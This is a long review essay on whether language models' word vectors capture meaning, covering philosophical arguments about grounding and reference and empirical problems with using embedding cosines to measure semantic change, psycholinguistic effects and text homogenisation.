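A thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. The octopus handles small talk well. But when the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the speaker asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

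The story combines a prediction about what the octopus can do with a claim about what its messages mean. Later language models have weakened the prediction. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear emergency, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reports that by then language models often answered questions like the one about the catapult plausibly. The paper therefore retells the story with an octopus that may never be detected. That leaves only the intuition that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, and intuitions about superintelligent octopuses are weak support for a premise.

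In a less fanciful example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to work out what a program outputs. Bender and Koller agree that the test is unfair, and use it to argue that code alone doesn't show what running it does. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but reply that a learner could use these only if its designers had equipped it to recognise them. This reply is doubtful, because a model that predicts the expected output from the rest of the file is already learning something about what the code does. Ordinary text contains similar material, such as questions followed by their answers.

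The second premise holds for BERT, which learned from books and Wikipedia. It doesn't hold for most chatbots, whose developers also train them on human feedback and often on images. Bender and Koller exempt models that learn from labelled relations between texts, such as whether one sentence implies another, so their argument doesn't apply to Sentence-BERT, which was trained on such labels.

It also does not rule out a semantic space. Bender and Koller accept that neural networks capture similarity of meaning, though they call this "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". A table can correctly record which paints look alike without having any paint on it. In the same way, a model could place "coconut" correctly relative to "mango" and "rope" even if nothing in the model refers to coconuts.

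### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither exists. Reference explains little of the meaning of even some terms for ordinary objects. Postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Nobody who knows the term has considered all of these, so the set of possible stamps can't be what they learned. They know, roughly, that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

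On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The physical law f = m·a, for example, connects force, mass and acceleration without defining each separately, and most people who use it couldn't say much more about what the terms refer to. Bender and Koller's octopus knows some parts of the role of "coconut" but lacks others, such as what one looks like. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

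They think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts helped to produce it, much as physicists can infer gravity from its effect on the moon's movements. They also cite a result from 1980 that a system with several dimensions can sometimes be reconstructed from a single measurement repeated over time. Text records only a little of what people think, but we can't tell from that alone how much a learner can recover. Their evidence includes a study in which a model trained only on text reproduced key parts of the geometry of colour.

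This reply gives the geometry of the vectors more importance than the others do. If meaning consists in relations among internal states, researchers can't tell from the training data whether a model has it and have to examine those relations. But the distance between vectors is a poor summary of a word's role. "Stamp" and "letter" should be fairly close in any good space. Because distance is the same in both directions, it can't show that people stick stamps on letters rather than the reverse.

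### Reference through other speakers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth suggests that conceptual roles also don't fix what a word refers to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the word has the same role in both languages, yet it refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

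In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) use this kind of example to defend language models. Suppose that all Luke has ever read about the mathematician Peano is one sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which was in fact Gödel's result. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano without knowing anything true and important about him. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out the same sentence would not refer to anyone because, unlike Luke, they don't belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Similarly, a person who can't tell elms from beeches can still say something false by calling an elm a beech.

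If reference works this way, the third premise of Bender and Koller's argument leaves out the history of the forms in a model's training text. That history connects the forms to things, whether or not the model has any access to it.

Mandelkern and Linzen hold that inheriting the connection depends on belonging to the community, and they leave open whether language models belong. Membership could require an intention to use words as others do, which ants lack and small children presumably have in some implicit form. Gary Ostertag doubts that language models have it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models' words can refer even if the models aren't members of the community.

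Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a language model's words refer, and they treat whether the model itself refers as a separate question. This approach is hard to reconcile with Westera and Boleda's position that only speakers refer. A defender of word vectors would have to choose between the two replies, or at least explain how the meaning of "refer" differs between them.

This kind of reference does not affect the vectors, which matters more for a semantic space. If someone on Twin Earth trained a BERT on exactly the same text as ours, with the same random starting values, every vector would be identical, though "water" would refer to a different liquid. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, no experiment with cosines could confirm it.

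### Grounding the vectors themselves

Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with the model's internal states as well as its words. They find five things that researchers call grounding:

- Referential: a connection between a representation and a thing in the world.
- Sensorimotor: a connection to a perception or movement.
- Relational: connections to other words.
- Communicative: agreement between speakers about what they mean.
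- Epistemic: a connection to a store of facts.

They argue that only referential grounding can give a vector a meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter. Connecting "dog" to an image of a dog inside the same system doesn't help by itself, because something must still connect the image to actual dogs.

The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions on an internal state. It must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. States learned from text meet the first condition indirectly, since people who have met dogs write about them. In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to argue that models meet the second. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world, so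 training favours states that carry the right information.

BERT had no such training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue only tentatively that word prediction might be enough for referential grounding, and mostly for narrow domains. For example, a network that predicts legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces. Predicting missing words in Wikipedia is much less constrained. A state that tracks how people write about dogs may work as well for this as one that tracks dogs themselves, so BERT is one of the weaker candidates for referential grounding.

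*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that such grounding is evidence of understanding, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what it achieves if it isn't. One answer is that a state that represents something can also misrepresent it, which a mere correlation can't do.

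However, grounding would not ensure that the distances between vectors match human judgements of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's representations have contents that don't correspond to human concepts. A BERT vector could then be about something real, and its distance from another vector could reflect a real difference that no human rater would recognise as a difference in meaning.

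### More than one kind of understanding

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of the disagreement may be about what "understand" means. In *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson accuse critics of treating language, meaning and understanding as uniform things that language models can't have. They argue that there are many kinds of each, and that language models acquire one kind of understanding, a structural understanding of language.

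The charge is fair against much of the public debate but less so against Bender and Koller, who say exactly what they mean by understanding. A critic can reject their definition as too narrow, but would need to explain why understanding shouldn't require recovering a speaker's intent. Sahlgren and Carlsson's point is more useful for word vectors, which don't need a single verdict because a space might represent similarity well, entailment badly and reference not at all.

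### "Dog" and "animal"

Emerson's objection would stand even if text contained everything a learner needs. It concerns the kind of object that could serve as a word's meaning:

1. Someone who knows what "dog" means can tell, at least in clear cases, which things are dogs.
2. A meaning must therefore separate the things a word is true of from the rest.
3. A single point in a space doesn't separate anything from anything.
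4. So a word's meaning isn't a point. It is more like a region of the space, or a function that takes a thing and returns whether the word applies.

Suppose the space is a line on which every object has a position, and a word's meaning is a region of that line. The region for "animal" runs from 0 to 10, the region for "dog" runs from 4 to 5, and a dog called Rex is at 4.5. "Rex is a dog" and "Rex is an animal" are both true because Rex lies in both regions. Every dog is an animal because the dog region lies inside the animal region, but not every animal is a dog. This relation, in which one word is more specific than another, is called hyponymy.

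Replacing each region with its midpoint gives 4.5 for "dog" and 5 for "animal". The points are close, but they don't show which word is more general. They don't even show that any dog is an animal, since regions from 4.4 to 4.6 and from 4.9 to 5.1 would have the same midpoints without overlapping.

Researchers have instead looked for hyponymy in the contexts where words occur, reasoning that "animal" might occur wherever "dog" does because every dog is an animal. But people tend to choose the more specific word when it matters. Emerson cites Laura Rimell's example that "mane" often occurs with "lion" and seldom with "animal". Placing each word near its more general terms is also a problem, because "bass" falls under "singer", "pitch" and "instrument", which would then have to be close to one another.

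Emerson shows that spreading the point out into a probability distribution doesn't solve the problem. The total probability must be 1, so if "dog" is spread evenly over a stretch of length 1, its density is 1, and if "animal" is spread evenly over a length of 10, its density is 0.1. At Rex's position, the density for "dog" is therefore ten times as high as for "animal", though both words are true of Rex. A function that returns the probability that a word applies doesn't have to total 1 across the space, so it can return 1 for both.

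Such functions can also represent vagueness. In a 1973 experiment by William Labov, people named typical cups and bowls consistently but wavered over objects in between. Similarly, a cross between a wolf and a dog might get 0.6 for "dog" and 1 for "animal". Emerson prefers to treat the 0.6 as a probability rather than a degree of truth, because degrees of truth can give the wrong result for longer sentences. In fuzzy logic, which uses degrees of truth, a common rule gives "or" the higher of its two values. "It is a dog or it isn't" would then get 0.6, the higher of 0.6 and 0.4, instead of the correct value of 1 that probability theory gives.

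Emerson admits that such functions are much harder to learn from text than vectors are, because the text doesn't include the things the words refer to. Models built this way have needed a lot of computation.

### A vector and the rule that uses it

The argument is right that a point and a measure of closeness aren't enough. It doesn't follow that a list of numbers can't represent a meaning, since the numbers can describe a region. Write "dog" as (4, 5) and "animal" as (0, 10), the ends of the two stretches. Each is now a single point in two dimensions, and two simple rules recover everything that the regions provided:

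- a word (a, b) is true of an object at x if a ≤ x ≤ b
- every (a, b) is a (c, d) if c ≤ a and b ≤ d

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, defend vectors along these lines. They compare a vector to the pair of whole numbers a computer can use to store a fraction. The pair (1, 2) represents one half only because the program adds pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd), which turns (1, 2) and (1, 3) into (5, 6). They propose that the mind likewise keeps one vector for "dog" and transforms it differently for each task, such as judging similarity, listing features, or placing dogs among mammals and animals.

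This answers the claim that vectors are the wrong kind of object, but shows only that some vectors, with the right rules, could do what Emerson wants. Whether BERT's vectors do is an empirical question. Cao and colleagues' probe found a little information in ModernBERT about which words are more general.

BERT gives each occurrence of "dog" its own vector, and together these vectors form a cloud. This cloud does not supply the missing region, because its points represent uses of the word rather than individual dogs. There is also no reason to expect it to lie inside the cloud for "animal". BERT is trained to predict which word fits a gap, and this favors keeping the vectors for the two words apart.

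### Competence and geometry

The interval example also separates two questions that the debate often runs together: whether a system handles meaning correctly in what it does, and whether the distances between its vectors represent meaning. Add "chair" as (11, 12), a stretch that contains no animals:

| Pair | Does the rule make every dog one? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" (4, 5) and "animal" (0, 10) | yes | 0.78 |
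| "dog" (4, 5) and "chair" (11, 12) | no | 0.998 |

The system makes no mistakes about dogs, animals or chairs, yet its vector for "dog" has a much higher cosine similarity to "chair" than to "animal". Piantadosi and colleagues describe working systems that go further by giving each symbol a random vector. In a space with many dimensions, almost all pairs of random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so "dog" would be no closer to "pooch" than to "tax". Such a system can still store facts, lists and family trees, and retrieve them by multiplying and dividing the vectors.

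A map of items can also match human judgements of similarity even though it can't be used to answer questions or draw inferences. Roger Shepard made such maps by placing items so that the distances between them matched people's similarity judgements. His method produced a colour wheel from ratings of colours.

We can therefore learn little about cosine from the success of current language models. A chatbot may explain the difference between a dog and an animal perfectly using vectors whose cosines are as misleading as those in the table. Its performance is evidence that it processes information about meaning, and evidence against the claim that training on text could never produce such behaviour.

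Early failures are no better as evidence. Bender and Koller cite work from 2019 in which BERT did surprisingly well at choosing the premise that completes an argument, until the researchers added examples that negated part of the original. Its accuracy then fell to chance, which suggests that it had relied on telltale words. That was a failure of competence in an early model, and current language models handle ordinary negation far better. But the test didn't measure distances, so neither the failure nor the improvement shows whether BERT puts "dog" at the right distance from "pooch".

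## Using the vectors to measure meaning

A measure has construct validity if it reflects what researchers use it to measure. Shoe size, for example, isn't a valid measure of children's reading ability, because a good reading course will improve a child's reading without changing their shoe size. Shoe size still predicts reading ability fairly well among children, because older children have bigger feet and more practice at reading. It is also reliable, since two people who measure the same child with a ruler will get the same answer.

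Word vectors can have the same defect. A text classifier can use anything in a vector that correlates with the right answer, including spelling, word frequency and text length. This may not matter to the classifier's users if its predictions are good, but it matters to a researcher who reports that a word's meaning has changed or that people's opinions have become more alike.

### Criteria for a measuring instrument

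Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, proposes four criteria for vectors that serve as scientific instruments, with a possible test for each:

- Geometric legibility: distances and directions are stable, and simple operations recover what they mean. Cosines should stay much the same when the researcher draws a different sample of texts.
- Traceability: the researcher can trace a result back to words. Raters who don't know the hypothesis should agree on what the nearest neighbours of a direction have in common.
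- Sensitivity to meaning, and robustness to everything else: paraphrases should be more similar than sentences that merely look alike.
- Cognitive plausibility: the space should fit the way people organise concepts. Its similarities should match people's ratings of typical examples best at the level of "chair", rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair".

Plisiecki proposes the tests without running them on any model, and gives the fourth criterion less weight than reliability. Stability alone is little evidence that a space captures meaning, since a space built from letter counts is perfectly stable. The third criterion comes closest to testing whether distances reflect meaning.

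### Paraphrases and near-identical sentences

Plisiecki's test for the third criterion is a ratio:

sensitivity contrast = similarity of paraphrases / similarity of look-alikes with different meanings

For example, "The hound attacked the mailman" is a paraphrase of "The dog bit the postman", and "The postman bit the dog" is a look-alike. If a space follows meaning, the paraphrase should be closer to the original than the look-alike is, and the ratio should be above 1.

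With word counts, the original and the paraphrase share only "the", which occurs twice in each, so their cosine is 4/7, or 0.57. The look-alike contains exactly the same words as the original, so its cosine is 1 and the ratio is 0.57. An average of static embeddings would give the paraphrase a higher cosine, because "dog" and "hound" have similar vectors. But averaging ignores word order, so the look-alike still has a cosine of 1, and the ratio cannot exceed 1.

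A contextual model can pass this test, although the ratio is misleading if all its cosines are high. Here are invented figures for two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| Look-alike | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| Random pair of sentences | 0.50 | 0.990 |
| Ratio | 0.84 | 1.002 |
| Ratio after subtracting the random cosine | 0.67 | 1.5 |

Model A clearly fails. Model B seems to barely pass, but its paraphrase is 0.006 above the random pair and its look-alike only 0.004. A simpler test would be to write a hundred such sets and count how often the paraphrase is closer than the look-alike. A model that follows wording rather than meaning would score near zero, and the count doesn't depend on how high the model's cosines generally are. The result applies only to the kinds of look-alike tested, so a model that handles word order well may still be sensitive to capital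 letters.

### The case for static embeddings

Plisiecki considers static embeddings a good default for measuring meaning. With one vector per word type, a researcher can build a scale from a list of words, project other words onto it, and inspect its nearest neighbours to see what it measures. Punctuation, sentence position and subwords mostly don't affect the result. With a contextual model, the researcher also has to choose a layer and justify the choice.

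*Neural text embeddings in psychological research* (2025), a guide for psychologists, suggests that static embeddings may generalise better across genres when researchers compare texts by cosine. It recommends word lists for measuring abstract qualities in the overall feel of a text, and contextual vectors made from a questionnaire for texts that resemble the questionnaire, such as answers to a related prompt.

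This argument is reasonable for questions about words in general, but it doesn't apply to questions about individual uses of a word. A static embedding can't show which sentences use "cell" for a phone, and it can't distinguish the dog that bites from the dog that gets bitten. Static embeddings also have confounds, since word frequency affects them and their neighbourhoods can change with the training run. Averaged BERT vectors are often a reasonable alternative for questions about words in general, because they match human similarity ratings about as well as static embeddings or better.

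### Detecting changes in word meaning

Contextual vectors seem ideal for historical linguistics, because a researcher can collect a word's occurrences from two periods and compare them directly. There are two common measures. Scale every vector to length 1, and let m₁ and m₂ be the averages for the two periods. Then:

distance between averages = 1 − cos(m₁, m₂)

average pairwise distance = 1 − m₁ · m₂

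The second is the average cosine distance between an earlier and a later occurrence. A third approach sorts all occurrences into clusters, treats each cluster as a sense, and checks whether the clusters' shares differ between periods.

Suppose a word has not changed, so that both averages equal m. The distance between averages is then 0, but the average pairwise distance is 1 minus the squared length of m. This is 0.2 for a word whose vectors lie close together, giving a squared length of 0.8, and 0.6 for a word whose vectors are more scattered, giving a squared length of 0.4. The second word seems to have changed three times as much as the first, though neither has changed. Frequent words tend to have scattered vectors in BERT, so the average pairwise distance should exaggerate their change.

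#### Inflected forms

Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, found that BERT's clusters often reflect the form of a word instead of its sense. They used English and German sentences from SemEval-2020 Task 1, the main benchmark for this problem, in which people had judged how closely pairs of uses were related. They clustered each word's vectors from the smaller BERT, then compared the clusters with two other groupings, one by the word's exact spelling and one by the senses derived from the human judgements. The scores below are about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one:

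| Clusters compared with | English, layer 1 | English, layer 12 | German, layer 1 | German, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.706 | 0.439 |
| Senses | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.033 | 0.119 |

In the first layer, the English clusters do little more than separate forms such as "plane" and "planes". Even in the last layer, they match spelling much better than sense. If one form becomes more common over time, its cluster grows and the word appears to have gained a sense. The spelling of the German word for a farm implement changed from "Ackergeräth" to "Ackergerät", and its clusters strongly reflected this change.

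Laicher and colleagues then replaced only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form. For German, the rank correlation between the clusters' change scores and human scores rose from 0.123 to 0.624 in the last layer. For English, it fell from 0.205 to 0.168, even though the effect of spelling had nearly disappeared. Spelling was therefore a large part of the problem in German, but something else was limiting the English scores.

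#### Changes of context

A change in what people write about can also look like a new sense. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, trained ELMo on about 127 million words of American English from the 1960s to the 2000s. They scored 690 words for change between neighbouring decades, combining the two distance measures. None of the ten highest scores reflected a clear gain or loss of a sense:

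- "Banish" changed in the 1990s because the collection included a 1996 novel with a character called Banish.
- "Indirectly" changed because of 27 sentences in one text about company shares, which people held "directly and indirectly".
- "Mg" changed because recipes began to list "mg cholesterol", a phrase that occurred 128 times in the 1990s and never before.
- "Progressive" had high scores in every decade because its contexts always vary.

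"Cell" acquired a new sense in the 2000s, and its vectors formed a new cluster for mobile phones, but its change score of 0.695 was slightly below the average for all words. The vectors for "phone" formed three stable clusters according to whether the word was a subject, an object or part of a compound such as "phone number", so a shift in grammar could also be mistaken for a shift in meaning.

These errors come from ELMo, and BERT may make them at different rates. Static embeddings made different mistakes on the same texts, and most of their top ten were first names, which are easy to filter out. Kutuzov and colleagues add that some of the contextual cases are errors only if "meaning" excludes changes in typical context. A strict distributionalist could say that "mg" changed, but a historian of the language would probably disagree. The researcher therefore has to define semantic change before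 measuring it.

#### Comparing the methods

Card (2023), in *Substitution-based Semantic Change Detection using Contextual Embeddings*, avoids comparing vectors. Card hides the target word in each sentence, has BERT predict what belongs there, and keeps the five most probable words. The change score depends on how much the collection of substitutes differs between periods. For "plane", common substitutes were "line", "point" and "surface" in 1810–1860, and "aircraft", "jet" and "airplane" in 1960–2010. These are rank correlations with human scores on the four SemEval languages and on GEMS, an older set of English words:

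| Method | GEMS | English | German | Latin | Swedish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static embeddings | 0.347 | 0.321 | 0.712 | 0.372 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Contextual vectors | 0.352 | 0.437 | 0.561 | 0.488 | 0.321 | 0.432 |
| Substitutes | 0.535 | 0.547 | 0.563 | 0.533 | 0.310 | 0.498 |

Substitutes did best on average, but static embeddings were far ahead in German and Swedish.

*A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024) tested several models under the same conditions in eight languages. Average pairwise distance worked best and clusters worked worst, although only the clusters could show which sense had changed. With pairwise distance, ordinary BERT averaged 0.449, while XL-LEXEME, a model with extra training on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, averaged 0.751. GPT-4 performed about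 as well as XL-LEXEME in English. According to *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), prompting ChatGPT was less accurate than using BERT-like models in later tests, but chatbots have improved so quickly that we can infer little about current ones from either result.

Some recent methods for detecting semantic change use more explicit linguistic information. *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026) tracks semantic frames, the kinds of situation that a word evokes, and did better than many static and contextual embeddings. *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026) tracks a word's grammatical partners. It overestimated the change in "face" because a few compounds became more or less common. Changes of context can therefore mislead methods without vectors too.

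The benchmark can't reliably separate similar scores. With only 37 English words, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.74. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, also found scanning errors, broken sentences and mislabelled words. For example, the sentences for the noun "land" include uses of the verb, as in sailing round an island "without landing". Agreement between the English annotators was only about 0.52. The official scores record no new sense for the German "Seminar", although Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department to a course.

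### Stability and context in psycholinguistics

Psychologists need vectors that are stable enough to represent a familiar word but flexible enough to reflect how a sentence changes its meaning. Günther, Bianchi and colleagues tested BERT's vectors on both requirements in *Meaning Modulations and Stability in Large Language Models*. For words in isolation, they used ratings of similarity and relatedness, the time people take to decide whether a string of letters is a word, and semantic priming, in which people recognise a word faster after a related one. They then tested whether the vectors could account for interactions between words and sentences, and for how context modifies a word's meaning.

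They concluded that BERT's vectors have a "stable semantic core" and shift systematically with context. The shifts weren't limited to dictionary senses, which supports the view that meaning varies continuously. A single model could therefore explain both how people understand a word on its own and how they adjust its meaning to fit a sentence.

This is good evidence that the vectors are useful in psycholinguistics, but they also vary systematically with position and spelling, not just meaning. Reaction-time tasks need particular care because people recognise common words faster than rare ones, and BERT's vectors reflect frequency. The vectors could therefore predict reaction times without representing meaning. A researcher would have to show that they still improve the predictions after accounting for frequency.

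BERT's response to context doesn't always resemble people's. In *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings*, averaged BERT vectors were generally better than word2vec at predicting how people rate the perceptual qualities of things, but adding a prompt with relevant context didn't improve the predictions and sometimes made them worse. People do respond to such cues; in an earlier experiment, a task that drew attention to shape increased priming for objects whose shape matters.

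Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, give an example of validating a measure before using it. To measure how far people differ in their understanding of a concept, they collected short personal definitions from 125 participants and compared them using sentence embeddings. The embeddings grouped the definitions by concept even after the researchers removed the concept's name. In a second test, the researchers used the embeddings to predict which things each person would count as falling under a concept. The predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, with chance at 50 per cent and a ceiling of 89.3 per cent set by people's own consistency. The measure therefore covers about a third of the distance from chance to the ceiling, which is an important limitation when using it to compare two individuals.

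### Text length and apparent homogenisation

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, social scientists have asked whether people's writing is becoming more alike. They often compute a vector for each text and track the average cosine between these vectors over time. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) re-examined one such result from an earlier study by Liu.

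The data consisted of about six million comments written between 2019 and 2025 on two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. The earlier study averaged word vectors from DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. After December 2022, similarity among right-leaning users of the conservative forum rose 0.0081 above its previous trend, while similarity among left-leaning users of the liberal forum changed far less. Only conservative discussion seemed to have become more uniform.

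To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 long comments to its first 10 words, then its first 20, and so on up to 150. The average cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968, an increase eight times as large as the reported effect, although the comments' authors and topics stayed the same. Averaging over more word vectors tends to raise cosines.

The average conservative comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell along with length and then levelled off. The rise estimated by the statistical model is the gap between similarity after December 2022 and a continuation of the earlier fall.

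Liu and Shu confirmed this with a placebo test, in which they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group and any month, and repeated the analysis fifty times. The placebo data contained no information about what conservatives were writing in a given month but still reproduced 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups. When Liu and Shu sorted comments into five bands by length and compared them only within each band, the difference fell from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The difference also disappeared when they started the trend in 2021, after most of the shrinkage.

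The same measure also produced a false rise on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Answers on two large technical forums grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and similarity rose by about 1.6 standard deviations, but the placebo rose more, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations.

The earlier result had held up under several statistical designs and ways of grouping the data. But all of these analyses used the same series of cosines, so their agreement was evidence of reliability, not validity. Liu and Shu acknowledge that they chose their corrected measure after discovering the problem, and that their significance test gives false positives two to three times as often as it should. Their finding that the two political camps became more alike between 2019 and 2022 is therefore less secure than their demonstration that the original measure was faulty.

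### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can reduce most of these problems, but no remedy is free:

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input one sentence at a time | Sentence position and influence from neighbouring sentences | Less context to settle a word's meaning |
| Choose the layer on held-out data | Arbitrary or favourable choice of layer | Needs labelled data that the final test can't reuse |
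| Average many occurrences | Accidents of single contexts | Loses differences between uses |
| Centre or standardise | Shared components and outlier dimensions | Depends on the reference sample and can distort comparisons of groups |
| Match for frequency and length | Both confounds | Needs more data and may remove real differences |
| Compare predicted substitutes | Cosine's dependence on a few coordinates, and the target's spelling | Slow, and limited to the model's vocabulary |
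| Fine-tune on sense data | Weak separation of meanings | Needs labels and adopts the annotators' idea of a sense |

The loss of context matters most in speech. In *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, Haket and Daniels (2024) clustered the uses of 24 words from British conversations. The clusters were least distinct when BERT received about nine subwords in total, close to the length of an average utterance, and most distinct when it received about forty on either side of the word. More distinct clusters may reflect topics rather than senses, but a human reader would often need more than nine subwords to identify a word's sense too. Using a longer passage as a single segment is a reasonable compromise, since it avoids the contrast between segment vectors, although neighbouring sentences still influence the word's vector.

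A layer that works for one purpose may not work for another. Using average pairwise distance in English, Laicher and colleagues got their best result from the last four layers (0.571, against 0.297 for the first layer). Using the distance between averages, they got their best result from the first four layers in English and from the last layer in German. The English benchmark has 37 words, which is hardly enough to set some aside for choosing a layer and still have enough for a test.

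Centring helps when one shared component dominates every cosine, but it can reverse a comparison between groups. Liu and Shu showed this using an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which writers who saw an idea from AI produced stories more alike than those of other writers. The effect also appeared in the original vectors from three models. After Liu and Shu centred the vectors by subtracting the overall average and rescaled each to length 1, the effect changed sign in all three models.

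Suppose two human-written stories are at (4, 3) and (4, −3) after centring, and two AI-assisted ones are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The AI-assisted stories are only 2 units apart, compared with 6 for the human-written ones, yet their cosine similarity is lower, at 0 compared with 0.28. This happens because the AI-assisted stories lie near the overall average and cosine ignores vector length. Squared distance to a group's own average avoids this problem because centring doesn't change that distance. Liu and Shu recommend computing it within bands of text length.

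Card's method corrects for word frequency because the raw scores depended strongly on it. Each word's score is its rank among background words whose frequency is within a factor of two of its own. The correction may have gone too far with "ounce", which human raters ranked 11th for change among the 37 English words and Card's method ranked last. If words of some frequencies really change more than others, the correction removes that difference along with the bias. Substitutes have the advantage that readers can inspect them, but they still depend on context, so a sudden influx of recipes would presumably change the substitutes for "mg" too.

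Fine-tuning on sense data brings the largest improvement in Periti and Tahmasebi's comparison. XL-LEXEME was trained on judgements about whether a word means the same in two sentences, and the benchmarks' scores come from very similar judgements. Its high correlation with those scores is good evidence that it measures what the benchmarks' annotators meant by a change of sense. A researcher studying something else, such as a shift in a word's connotations or surrounding topics, would have to validate the model for that purpose.
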